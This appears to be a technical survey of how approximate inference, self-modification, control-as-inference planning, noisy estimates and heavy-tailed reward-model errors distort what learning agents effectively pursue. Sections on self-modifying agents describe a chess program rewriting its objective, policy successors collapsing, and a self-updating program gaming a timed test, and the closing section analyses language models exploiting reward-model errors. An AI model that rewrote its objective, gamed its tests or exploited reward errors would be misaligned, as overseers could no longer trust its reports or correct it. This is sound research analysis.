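Each order of the KL divergence allows a different failure, so a natural remedy is to limit both. A limit on KL(q‖p) stops the agent from returning forever to an arm that the evidence has ruled out, and a limit on KL(p‖q) stops it from dropping the best arm. In *Generalized Bayesian Upper Confidence Bound with Approximate Inference for Bandit Problems*, Huang, Lam and colleagues (2022) proved that with both limits in place, regret need not grow much faster than √T, whatever the size of the limits. Their result applies to arms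 with rewards of either 0 or 1, and to a different algorithm, which takes an optimistic estimate for each arm from the upper end of its approximate posterior and chooses the arm with the highest estimate, rather than drawing at random.

*Bayesian Bandit Algorithms with Approximate Inference in Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Huang, Lam and Zhang, 2024) extends the result to a form of Thompson sampling for problems in which an arm's average reward is a weighted sum of its known features. With limits on two other members of the α-divergence family, again one for each direction, the approximation worsens only the constants in the guarantee, and regret still grows roughly as √T.

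However, two-way limits are not enough for ordinary Thompson sampling. The narrow approximation in the example has a fixed error in both directions, 1.5 one way and 7.7 the other. It makes the agent behave exactly like one that draws from its exact posterior but assumes that rewards vary only 0.3 times as much as they do, and that its prior is correspondingly more reliable. Fan and Glynn show that with normally distributed rewards, the regret of an agent that assumes too little noise grows roughly as

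T^(1 − s), where s = assumed variance / actual variance

Here s is 0.3², or 0.09, so regret grows as T^0.91. The agent would have to run more than 2,000 times as long to halve its average loss per step. The algorithm of Huang, Lam and Zhang avoids this by drawing from a posterior that it widens by a slowly growing factor.

### How much depends on an adversary

The first two theorems use a q constructed to do as much harm as possible, and a real approximation method may not produce such a q. Huang, Lam and Zhang warn against reading their negative results as predictions. When they simplified the posterior's covariance in problems with 10 arms, regret barely changed.

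Fan and Glynn's result is more worrying, because it needs only a common modelling mistake and no adversary. Large regret most often arises when the best arm gives low rewards in its first few trials and the agent then rarely tries it again. But the harm depends smoothly on the size of the mistake. Regret grows roughly as √T if the agent understates the variance by half, and roughly as T^0.1 if it understates it by 10%.

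Overstating the noise adds much less regret. The wide agent in the example behaves as though rewards varied 4.5 times as much as they do. By the same theory, its regret is eventually about 20 times that of the exact agent, or roughly 220 after a million steps. Unlike the agent in the first theorem, it gradually stops choosing arm 2. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) recommends widening the posterior by a logarithmic factor so that statisticians can draw valid conclusions from the data the agent collects, and proves that this increases regret by only a logarithmic factor. A learning agent is therefore usually safer with an approximation that is too wide than with one that is too narrow, at least if it has many steps in which to make up for the extra exploration.

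As q shrinks to a point, the narrow agent always chooses the arm with the highest estimated average. This is optimal for an agent that cares only about its next reward, so we can call that its effective objective. This objective also predicts new behaviour, namely that the agent will abandon an arm after a poor start and rarely go back to it. Someone who watched only one run might conclude that the agent liked arm 2, but it would have stuck to arm 1 if its prior had favoured that arm. The wide agent resembles one that values information more than its task warrants. The agent in the first theorem keeps choosing the worse arm at a fixed rate even after it has nothing left to learn, and no objective explains this better than random error does.

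### Agents that can rewrite themselves

A bandit agent's errors affect its evidence but not its program. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) model an agent that can also change its program. At each step it chooses an action and the *policy*, or complete rule for choosing actions, that it will use at the next step. Their example is a chess program that finds a bug that lets it replace its objective with one that is always fully satisfied. The change looks ideal if the program judges the future by whatever objective it will have by then. If it uses its current objective instead, it will foresee that the change would make it stop trying to win, and it will leave its objective alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that being able to modify itself is harmless to a perfectly rational agent that foresees the effects of its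 changes and judges them by its current objective.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked whether this still holds for agents that are only nearly rational. In their model, the agent receives between 0 and 1 unit of utility per step, and each step of delay multiplies utility by a discount factor γ. The highest possible discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99. They considered four kinds of imperfection and derived a limit on how much value each can lose the agent.

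| Agent | Imperfection | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned | Its utility for a step is wrong by up to ε | 2ε / (1 − γ) |
| Ignorant | Its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) |
| Impatient | It discounts the future too steeply | Depends on both discount factors |
| Imperfect optimiser | Judged from the start, its plan falls short of the best by up to ε | ε / γ^(t−1) after t steps, up to 1/(1 − γ) |

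Only the last limit causes errors that grow over time. The first three agents plan perfectly by their own standards, so they never switch to a policy they consider worse than their current one. Being able to modify themselves therefore doesn't increase how much they can lose.

The designers can still lose a great deal. Suppose an impatient agent uses a discount factor of 0.99 when its designers' factor is 0.999. The first 69 steps are worth slightly more to the agent than all later steps together, so it would rather have full utility for 69 steps and none afterwards than none for 69 steps and full utility from then on. This choice loses about 867 out of a possible 1,000 by the designers' reckoning. The agent's effective objective is clear, since it is the designers' objective with a shorter horizon. The loss shrinks smoothly to zero as the agent's discount factor approaches theirs.

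### How false beliefs compound over a long plan

The ignorant agent's limit shows how much small errors can matter over a long plan. If the agent's probabilities for each observation are wrong by up to ε, its probabilities for a whole sequence of t observations can be wrong by up to 1 − (1 − ε)^t. When ε is 0.01, that is 63% after 100 steps. The discounted sum of these errors is the most the agent can misjudge any single plan. Tětek and colleagues then double this amount, because the agent may overrate the plan it chooses and underrate the best one.

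To show that the size of the limit is realistic, they construct an environment that works like a fragile machine. It yields 1 unit of utility per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards. A careful action never breaks it, while a careless one breaks it with probability 2ε. The agent wrongly believes that either action breaks it with probability ε, so it is indifferent between them and may take the careless action every time. In another version, each of the agent's probabilities is randomly too high or too low. The table shows the results of their formulas with γ = 0.99. The last column is for a variant of the first version in which a breakage loses only one step's utility.

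| ε | Limit | Worst-case errors | Random errors (at least) | Worst-case errors, breakage lasts one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.001 | 18.0 | 16.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 66.4 | 11.0 | 2.0 |

Random errors do less harm than worst-case ones, but they don't cancel out, because the agent tends to choose actions whose risks it has underestimated. Large losses depend more on whether the damage is permanent than on whether the errors are worst-case. With an error of 0.01, the agent loses two thirds of the attainable value if the damage is permanent, but only 2% if it lasts for one step.

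For a given discount factor, the loss falls smoothly to zero as ε does, but keeping it small requires much more accuracy as the agent plans further ahead. An error of 0.0001 permits a loss of 2% of the attainable value when γ is 0.99, and 18% when γ is 0.999. When γ is 0.99, any error above about 0.0101 makes the limit on the loss larger than 100, the most the agent could lose, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

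An observer could also easily describe the agent as pursuing another objective. If the observer assumed that the agent's beliefs were accurate, they would conclude that it did not care whether the machine broke. That explanation would fit the agent's behaviour for as long as the false belief lasted.

### How rewriting can let an error grow

The imperfect optimiser is the only one of the four whose performance can deteriorate exponentially. Suppose its initial plan, measured from the start, falls short of the best possible by at most 1 out of 100. A loss that begins at step t is discounted by a factor of γ^(t−1). With γ at 0.99, this factor falls to 0.01 after about 460 steps, so a plan that loses everything from then on still stays within the limit of 1. In the worst case that Tětek and colleagues construct, the agent repeatedly replaces its policy with a new one. The policies act perfectly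 until roughly that point, and every later one takes the worst available action forever.

Greater accuracy only postpones the collapse. If the permitted error is 100 times smaller, the collapse can come after about 920 steps. Steeper discounting brings it forward. With γ at 0.9, an initial shortfall of 1% allows a total loss after about 45 steps. The collapse matters little if the designers value the future as the discount factor implies, because they lose at most 1 in total. It does matter if they introduced discounting to make planning easier and care about later steps as much as early ones.

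This worst case is more contrived than the others. An agent with a fixed program and a step counter could meet the same condition at the start, behave well for 460 steps, and then behave badly. Self-modification looks uniquely dangerous in the comparison partly because Tětek and colleagues require an agent that cannot rewrite itself to be nearly optimal in every situation, but require this of the self-modifying agent only at the start. The difference has some justification, because a rewrite can remove an agent's ability to plan, while a fixed program keeps whatever ability it has. They also prove that the loss stays within ε wherever the current policy still meets the standard, so the danger comes from successors that no longer meet it.

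The model also includes nothing that pushes the agent towards such successors. The theorem shows that an agent can collapse even if it starts out near-optimal, but not that this is likely. Tětek and colleagues accept this, and explain that they study worst cases because powerful systems need guarantees. They also assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time, and that nobody can correct it.

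*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a mechanism that would push an agent in the wrong direction. In its example, a program replaces itself whenever a new version scores higher on a test with a time limit. The test counts the questions a version answers correctly within the limit, while the true score counts all those it would eventually answer correctly. Over k updates, the test score can rise from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. This can happen without an adversary, for example if each update speeds up one slow but correct answer and breaks another.

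The imperfect optimiser's initial near-optimality does not constrain what it does after the first few hundred steps, so it can fail in any direction. At any fixed date, its value loss is graceful, since ε/γ^(t−1) shrinks with ε, but for any ε above zero, a total loss becomes possible at some later date. The self-updating program, by contrast, has a clear effective objective, which is to answer as many questions as possible within the time limit.

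A steady drift of this kind is easier to catch. *The Self-Improvement Problem* recommends keeping the quick test for ordinary updates and occasionally re-testing with a longer time limit, which would reveal the broken answers. For agents that modify how they learn, *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) proposes limiting in advance the capacity of the whole set of predictors their changes could ever reach. This limit is necessary to preserve general guarantees that the agents can still learn from data. It is an open question how fast a program could drift between the longer tests if its updates adapted to the testing schedule.

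## Planning by probabilistic inference and the preference for risk it creates

The agents described so far went wrong because they approximated, but the planning methods known as *control as inference* go wrong even when their calculations are exact. These methods turn planning into a question about probabilities, so any tool for computing a posterior can also choose actions. If the environment is at all random, the exact answer can make the agent take reckless risks, and a common approximation largely corrects this.

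### Choosing by assuming success

Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, sets out the standard version. At each step an agent in state s takes an action a and receives a reward r(s, a). The method adds an imaginary yes-or-no variable to the agent's model of the world at every step, meaning "this step was optimal". Its probability is

P(step optimal | s, a) = exp( r(s, a) )

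A probability can't exceed 1, so rewards must be zero or negative. Subtracting the highest possible reward from all of them ensures this without changing any choice. The agent starts by treating all actions as equally likely. It then conditions on every step having been optimal, as though it had observed this, and reads off the new probability of each action. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for a whole course of events, or trajectory, is

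P(trajectory | every step optimal) ∝ P(trajectory) × exp(total reward)

If each action has only one possible outcome, the first factor is the same for all possible trajectories, so the most probable trajectory is the one with the highest reward. But in a random environment, the first factor depends on chance as well as the agent's choices.

To compute the posterior, the agent works backwards from the last step. The probability that this step and all later ones are optimal is exp(r) times the average of the same probability over the possible next states. Write Q(s, a) for the logarithm of this probability after taking action a, and V(s′) for its logarithm at the next state s′. Then

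Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + ln E[ exp( V(s′) ) ]

An expected-utility maximiser would add the plain average E[V(s′)] instead. Taking exponentials before averaging lets one excellent outcome outweigh many bad ones.

Suppose the agent chooses once between a sure reward of 1 and a gamble with a 1% chance of 10 and otherwise nothing. The gamble is worth 0.1 on average. Exact inference scores the sure reward at 1 and the gamble at

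ln( 0.01·e^10 + 0.99·e^0 ) ≈ ln(221) ≈ 5.4

The posterior probability of gambling is 98.8%.

This arithmetic is correct. The agent has worked out what it probably did, given that things turned out well. But that doesn't make the action a good choice, just as lottery tickets aren't a good investment merely because every winner bought one.

Conditioning on success also raises the agent's estimate of the chance that the gamble pays out, to 99.6%. The score of 5.4 is the average reward at those inflated odds, 9.96, minus the KL divergence of the inflated odds from the true ones, 4.56. Levine describes this as an agent that believes it can control the *dynamics*, the rules by which actions lead to outcomes, but is penalized for departing from the true ones. The KL divergence is that penalty.

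### What exact inference pursues

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, give a name and a formula to the objective behind such scores. It is the *exponential utility* of the total reward R:

(1/λ) · ln E[ exp(λR) ]

The example uses λ = 1. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes ordinary expected reward. Higher values of λ make the agent more attracted to risk.

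This effective objective is clear and predicts new choices. At λ = 1, for instance, the agent will prefer a chance at 10 to a sure 1 whenever that chance exceeds about 1 in 12,800. The agent's choices would also fit ordinary preferences combined with an unreasonable faith in its luck. But a preference for risk fits its model of the world better, because the model still assigns the gamble a 1% chance of paying out and only the planning step inflates the odds.

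The direction of the failure is entirely predictable, but the value loss has no upper limit. If losing the gamble gave −1,000,000 instead of 0, the average outcome would be about −990,000, yet the gamble would still score 5.4. The loss adds almost nothing to the score because exp(−1,000,000) is practically zero. This can happen even when the environment is only slightly random, since a tiny chance of a large enough prize is sufficient.

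### Forbidding the agent to choose its luck

Levine devotes a section of the tutorial to the question of which objective the procedure optimises. When outcomes are certain, it maximises expected reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. When they are random, the objective also contains terms for the dynamics, and these create the attraction to risk. The remedy is *structured variational inference*. As in the reactor example, the agent minimises KL(q‖p), where p is the exact posterior. But q must now use the true dynamics, so the agent can adjust only its policy, here the probability π(a | s) of each action in each state:

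q(trajectory) = P(first state) × product over steps of [ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a) ]

The true dynamics appear in both q and p, and cancel out of the divergence. Minimising it is then equivalent to maximising

E[ sum over steps of r(s, a) + H(π) ]

Here H(π) = −Σ π(a | s) ln π(a | s) is the policy's *entropy*, which is zero if the agent always takes the same action in a given state and highest if it picks at random. Objectives of this form are called *maximum-entropy* objectives. The best policy follows from three equations:

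Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

V(s) = ln Σ exp( Q(s, a) ), summed over actions

π(a | s) = exp( Q(s, a) − V(s) )

These equations again use the plain average of future value. The last one is the *softmax* or Boltzmann rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its value. Researchers also use it to model how people choose. If the agent starts from a default policy instead of treating all actions as equally likely, the entropy bonus becomes a penalty for leaving the default. This kind of penalty also appears in tree search.

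In the example, the gamble is now worth 0.1, and the agent takes the sure reward with probability e^1 / (e^1 + e^0.1), or about 71%. Its average reward is 0.74, compared with 1 for an ideal agent and 0.11 for one that draws its action from the exact posterior.

The restricted distribution is a very poor approximation to that posterior. Its KL error is about 4.1, roughly 80 times that of the belief that misled the reactor controller. It still leads to better decisions because the exact posterior was the wrong distribution to plan with, and the restriction rules out the part of it that did the harm.

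The entropy bonus remains, and a *temperature* α controls its size. Dividing all rewards by α is equivalent to multiplying the bonus by α. At a temperature of 0.2, the agent takes the sure reward 99% of the time. A policy that always took the best action would get no bonus, so the softmax policy's expected reward can fall short of that policy's by at most the softmax policy's own bonus, which is at most α·ln n per step for n actions. The value loss therefore shrinks smoothly to zero as the temperature does.

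In the unrestricted version, where α is 1/λ, no temperature gets the agent to take the sure reward more than 54% of the time. Lowering the temperature pushes the gamble's score towards 10, the best possible outcome. Raising it brings the score down towards 0.1 but makes the choice almost random.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues avoid this conflict by choosing the policy with the highest score instead of drawing actions at random, so λ can approach zero. They compared methods on 5,000 small artificial planning problems. An approximate version of their method chose better actions than the usual kinds of exact inference when the environment was highly random, but some of the exact methods did better when it was nearly deterministic.

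### What counts as success

Whether conditioning on success makes an agent reckless depends largely on how the probability of success rises with reward. The table applies four definitions of success to the same choice, with the agent initially equally likely to take either option.

| Probability of success with reward r | Sure 1 | Gamble | How often the agent takes the sure 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential: exp(r − 10) | 0.0001 | 0.010 | 1% |
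| Logistic: 1 / (1 + exp(−r)) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 59% |
| Proportional: r / 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 91% |
| Threshold: 1 if r is above 5, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0% |

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies agents that imitate their own successful attempts, a common way to train language models. If the probability of success is proportional to reward, maximising it also maximises expected reward. Russo proves that exact conditioning on success then never makes the policy worse. When the method fails, it does so by barely changing the policy. For example, if an agent chooses equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of conditioning raises its overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain.

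Engineers often count an attempt as successful only if its reward passes a threshold. Russo shows how this can go wrong using an example with 100 slot-machine arms. One arm reliably pays about 0.9, while the others average 0.5 but often pay close to 0 or 1. A moderately high threshold favours the reliable arm and works better than the proportional rule, but a very high one favours the volatile arms and makes the policy worse than choosing at random.

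*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) uses the logistic definition and explains why the exponential one fails in tasks where payoffs drift over time. For a normally distributed payoff, the log of the expected exponential is the mean plus half the variance, so greater uncertainty counts as extra reward. An agent using the exponential definition does worse than one that never explores, and the gap is widest where the payoffs drift fastest.

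Another approach is to average over chance outcomes before comparing policies. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) computes a posterior over whole policies, with a density that depends on each policy's expected return. A policy therefore gets no extra weight for the trajectories in which it was lucky.

### Luck and ignorance

Levine's correction assumes that the agent knows the probabilities of different outcomes. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue, 2023) objects that the usual formulation ignores the agent's uncertainty about its environment, so the posteriors it computes can be arbitrarily far from the true ones. In the paper's example, an agent moves along a chain of states. At each state it can move right, for a tiny penalty, or leave. The reward at the far end is either +1 or −1, with equal probability, and stays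 the same in every episode.

A maximum-entropy agent averages the two possible rewards to zero, so it assigns almost equal value to its actions and leaves half the time at every state. If the end is 20 moves away, the agent needs about a million episodes to reach it. Thompson sampling, the method from the bandit problems, needs two episodes on average because it picks one hypothesis about the reward and acts on it for a whole episode.

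Tarbouriech and colleagues propose instead to estimate how likely the truly optimal policy is to visit each state and take each action there. Moving right is optimal only if the end gives a reward of +1, so an agent that has begun to move right should keep going. Computing these probabilities exactly is too hard in most problems, but their approximation, VAPOR, reaches the end of the chain in the first episode, so approximating a better objective again works better than using the convenient one.

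VAPOR is also optimistic, but about something the agent can learn. If the reward turns out to be +1, the agent can collect it in every later episode, whereas winning a gamble once doesn't improve the odds next time. Whether optimism helps therefore depends on whether the agent is uncertain about a lasting fact or a chance outcome. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows formally that optimistic value estimates correspond to risk-seeking objectives, and uses this connection to design learning algorithms.

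### The same choice under active inference

*Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience that also treats action as inference. Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, argue that it differs from control as inference mainly in how it encodes goals. Control as inference adds the optimality variable to an unbiased model of the world, whereas active inference biases the model itself, so that the agent expects to observe what it prefers and acts to make that happen.

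The agent scores each plan by its *expected free energy*, where lower is better. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, divide it into three parts:

G(plan) = risk + ambiguity − novelty

Risk is the KL divergence of the agent's predicted distribution over outcomes from its preferred distribution, which gives each outcome a probability proportional to exp(reward). Ambiguity measures how unpredictable observations would be even if the agent knew the true state, and novelty is how much it expects to learn about its environment.

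In the example, the agent knows the odds and sees the result, so only risk matters. The risk is 9.00 for the sure reward and 9.84 for the gamble, and a softmax choice takes the sure reward about 70% of the time. This is close to the maximum-entropy agent's 71%, but for a slightly different reason: matching a preferred distribution favours some spread in outcomes, so the gamble counts as 0.16 instead of 0.1.

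This calculation takes the predictions directly from the agent's model. The full objective in the paper also includes a penalty for predictions that depart from the model. If the agent can adjust its predictions to minimise this full objective, the optimism returns, and the agent favours the gamble over the sure reward by about 5.5 to 1.

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, likewise conclude that the terms for expected free energy alone do not produce a proper planner. They add a correction from Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues that removes the bonus for varied actions, and say the result maximises expected reward when the information-seeking terms are left out. That is true if the dynamics are fixed or λ is close to zero. At λ = 1 with adjustable dynamics, the gamble still scores 5.4 under the corrected formula.

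A maze experiment by Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries may show this remaining attraction to risk. The agent can take a safe reward of 0.33 or choose a goal location, with a reward of +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. It can also consult a cue that reveals the right location. An agent with neither correction always took the safe option, perhaps because many sequences of actions lead there. With only the planning correction, the agent took the safe option 64% of the time, never consulted the cue, and averaged 0.18. A blind guess has an average reward of 0, but its exponential utility is 0.43, above the safe 0.33. The active-inference agent consulted the cue every time and averaged 1.00.

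The planning correction can still help. In a grid world where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, it raised the success rate from 4% to 89%, and active inference did no better. In the grid worlds of Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, however, the correction helped only a little, and most of the improvement came from the terms for ambiguity and novelty. An ideal planner would not need a separate preference for information, because it could foresee how it would use what it learned. The ambiguity and novelty terms partly make up for the lack of that foresight.

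Active inference and control as inference don't guarantee good learning. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026) prove in *What Information Buys in Active Inference* that with softmax choice, the regret of both methods can grow linearly with the number of episodes. The single-choice example shows one reason: at a fixed temperature of 1, the maximum-entropy agent loses 0.26 on average each time it chooses, however often it repeats the choice. Always taking the best-scoring action isn't enough either, because the novelty bonus fades too quickly. After N visits, the bonus shrinks roughly as 1/N, while the error in the agent's estimates shrinks only as 1/√N, so the agent can abandon the best action too early. Using the square root of novelty, suitably scaled, fixes this. Regret then grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps, provided that the agent's simplified description of its environment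 loses nothing that matters.

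## Choosing the best of many noisy estimates

An agent that can't calculate the exact value of its options usually estimates each one and takes the option with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the agent should expect the option it picks to be worse than estimated, because overestimated options are more likely to be picked. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse. Depending on how the errors are distributed, it can be harmless or can cancel everything the agent gains by choosing.

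### Why the winner disappoints

Suppose every option is truly worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1.

| Number of options | Average highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

The agent expects to gain this much but gains nothing, though no other option would have been better. The overestimate does harm only if the agent also uses it for something else, such as deciding how much to pay. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common case in which organisations test many changes in randomised experiments and launch the ones that look best, so they tend to overestimate the effects of what they launch.

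If the options differ in value, the agent overrates its choice by less, but it can also choose wrongly. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, give figures for three options whose true values are evenly spaced. When the spacing is one standard deviation, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54 on average. When it is three, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error.

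If the errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every option, and the agent had no prior reason to favour any of them, the option with the highest estimate still has the highest expected value. The agent's effective objective is then the ideal one, and the agent loses value only because it lacks information. If no estimate is wrong by more than ε, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best.

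### A bonus for being poorly understood

The agent's ranking goes wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 post by the blogger titotal, simulates a charity evaluator that compares 30 programmes by lives saved per million dollars. The programmes' true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for 15 well-studied programmes and 200 for 15 speculative ones. An evaluator that picks the programme with the highest estimate chooses a speculative one 93% of the time, although speculative programmes are no better on average. It would save nearly twice as many lives by always picking the well-studied programme with the highest estimate.

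Smith and Winkler's remedy is *Bayesian shrinkage*, which pulls each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand:

revised value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

The table applies this to a typical top-ranked programme of each kind.

| | Well-studied | Speculative |
|---|---|---|
| Average highest estimate among 15 | 194 | 388 |
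| α | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Revised value | 155 | 78 |

The speculative programme looks twice as good but is actually half as good. With the correction, titotal's evaluator chose a well-studied programme 90% of the time. It picked the better of the two top-ranked programmes about 75% of the time, up from about 30%. If the prior is right, the revised values also remove the disappointment. Each one is already an average over all the true values that could have produced the estimate, so choosing the highest adds no bias.

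The formula also shows what the uncorrected agent in effect pursues. With a prior mean of 0, its raw estimate equals

revised value + (spread of errors / spread of true values)² × revised value

It therefore in effect maximises expected value plus a bonus for being poorly understood, which is 25% for a well-studied programme and 400% for a speculative one. For options that look worse than the prior mean, the bonus becomes a penalty. A promising option should therefore tend to lose its appeal as evidence about it accumulates. An observer could equally say that the agent ignores its prior.

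The correction is hard to apply outside a simulation because the evaluator can't observe the true values and has to guess both spreads. Errors shared across options reduce the curse, so an evaluator that treats them as independent will correct too much. The charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction for the curse, but it multiplies one estimate for deworming programmes by 0.13 because the evidence comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal warns against adding a second discount for the same weakness, but still suspects that GiveWell's method favours uncertain programmes.

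### Overestimates that feed on themselves

*Q-learning* is a standard method by which an agent learns the value Q(s, a) of each action a in each state s. After receiving a reward r and reaching a new state s′, it moves its estimate towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and γ is the discount factor. Taking the maximum of noisy estimates makes the target too high on average, and the agent then uses the inflated value in its targets for earlier states.

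*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated this with roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or stop playing for a reward of $0, and almost every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of learning with γ at 0.95, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. An agent that acted on these values would never stop gambling. But its value loss would be far smaller than its overestimate, because losing 5.3 cents at every step forever adds up to only about $1.05 after discounting.

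Van Hasselt's remedy, the *double estimator*, keeps two sets of estimates based on separate data. The agent picks the action that looks best in one set and takes its value from the other. An error that makes an action look good in one set is unlikely to recur in the other. The resulting value can be too low, because the selected action is sometimes not the best one. In the roulette game, the double estimator approached the true values much faster.

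The same bias affects DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) found that DQN overestimated values in all 49 Atari games tested. The paper also showed that the effect doesn't require randomness. When curves were fitted to exact values at a few points, they were wrong between those points, and the highest of ten curves was too high almost everywhere. A limited agent can therefore overestimate its prospects even in a fully predictable world.

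If the agent overrates every action equally, its choices don't change. DQN played Pong optimally despite slightly overestimating the value of its actions, but in Asterix and Wizard of Wor its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply. A modified version, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network to value the chosen action. It raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of human level. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede.

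An older copy shares many of the current network's errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated values in 56 of 57 games. The paper's algorithm trains two sets of values on different samples of experience, as in van Hasselt's original method. It reduced the overestimate in 42 games and raised the score in 47. However, the least biased version did not play best. Using two completely separate networks often led to underestimates and improved scores less, and giving each network its own store of experience as well made play substantially worse. Reducing bias can therefore do more harm than good if it makes learning harder.

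### Searching a learned model

Some planners learn a model of their environment and then search it for the best plan. They can compare millions of plans, so the curse can be severe. (Errors in the network that the game-playing program AlphaZero uses to judge positions create a similar problem.) Suppose the true values of the plans and the model's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking of 1,000 plans then has a predicted value of 4.6 and a true value of 2.3. For the best-looking of a million, the values are 6.9 and 3.4. In this example, searching more plans widens the gap between predicted and true value but still leads to a better plan.

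In this example, the value loss grows gradually with the size of the errors. With a perfect model, the best of 1,000 plans would deliver 3.2, so the planner loses about 0.9. If the standard deviation of the errors falls to 0.1, the loss falls to about 0.02, because the loss from small errors is roughly proportional to the square of their standard deviation.

Real models are usually less reliable in situations that were rare in their training data. A planner that picks the plan with the highest estimated score tends to favour those situations, because larger errors produce larger overestimates. For instance, a simulated robot might appear to run impossibly fast because its plan exploits a mistake in the learned physics. A common remedy is to train several models on the same data and lower a plan's score where their predictions disagree.

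### Why the largest errors matter most

So far the errors have had *light tails*, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. The table compares the two kinds of error for options whose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The errors have a standard deviation of 1.73 in both columns, but in the last column they follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has heavy tails.

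| Estimated value | Average true value, normal errors | Average true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

If errors are normally distributed, an option with an estimate of 10 probably has both a high true value and a large error, since an error large enough to produce that estimate alone is very unlikely. If errors are heavy-tailed, a very large error alone is the most likely explanation, so the estimate is weak evidence of the option's true value. An agent that knew this would prefer an option with an estimate of 3 to one with an estimate of 10, even though both estimates are equally noisy.

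Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove general versions of both patterns in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. The paper considers an agent that accepts only options whose estimated value is above some threshold. If the errors are independent of true value and have tails lighter than any exponential, and true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold increases the average true value without limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and very large ones are much more common than very good options, the average true value eventually returns to that of an option picked at random. Exponentially distributed errors give a result in between. With a mean error of 1 in the example above, the average true value levels off at 1.

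Smaller errors only postpone this. If the heavy-tailed errors in the table were 100 times smaller, the agent could choose among tens of millions of options before error became as likely as true value to explain the winner. For any fixed number of options, the value loss shrinks smoothly to zero as the errors do. But however small the errors are, an agent that selects from enough options gains nothing by selecting. It is also hard to say what such an agent pursues, other than whatever its measure overrates most. If its designers rebuilt the measure from new data, the largest errors would probably fall on different options, and the agent would choose something different. The same problem can arise with any estimate that an agent maximises, including an estimate of what people would want on reflection.

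### Training against a learned reward

Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People judge the model's replies, a second model called a *reward model* learns to predict their judgements, and training then adjusts the language model to earn high predicted rewards. Because the reward model makes errors, developers also penalise departures from the original language model π₀. The trained model π maximises

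E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀)

Here U is the predicted reward, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty is unreliable if the errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the predicted rewards for the original model's replies follow the heavy-tailed distribution from the table, so that a reward above a million occurs about once in a quintillion replies. If training makes such replies occur once in 100,000 times and changes nothing else, the average reward rises by about 15, but the KL divergence from the original model is only 0.0003. If the rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 37.5. Users gain almost nothing, since 99,999 replies in 100,000 are of the same quality as before.

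The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(U/β). If U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error, this factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Good replies therefore become more common, however exp(X/β) changes the distribution of errors.

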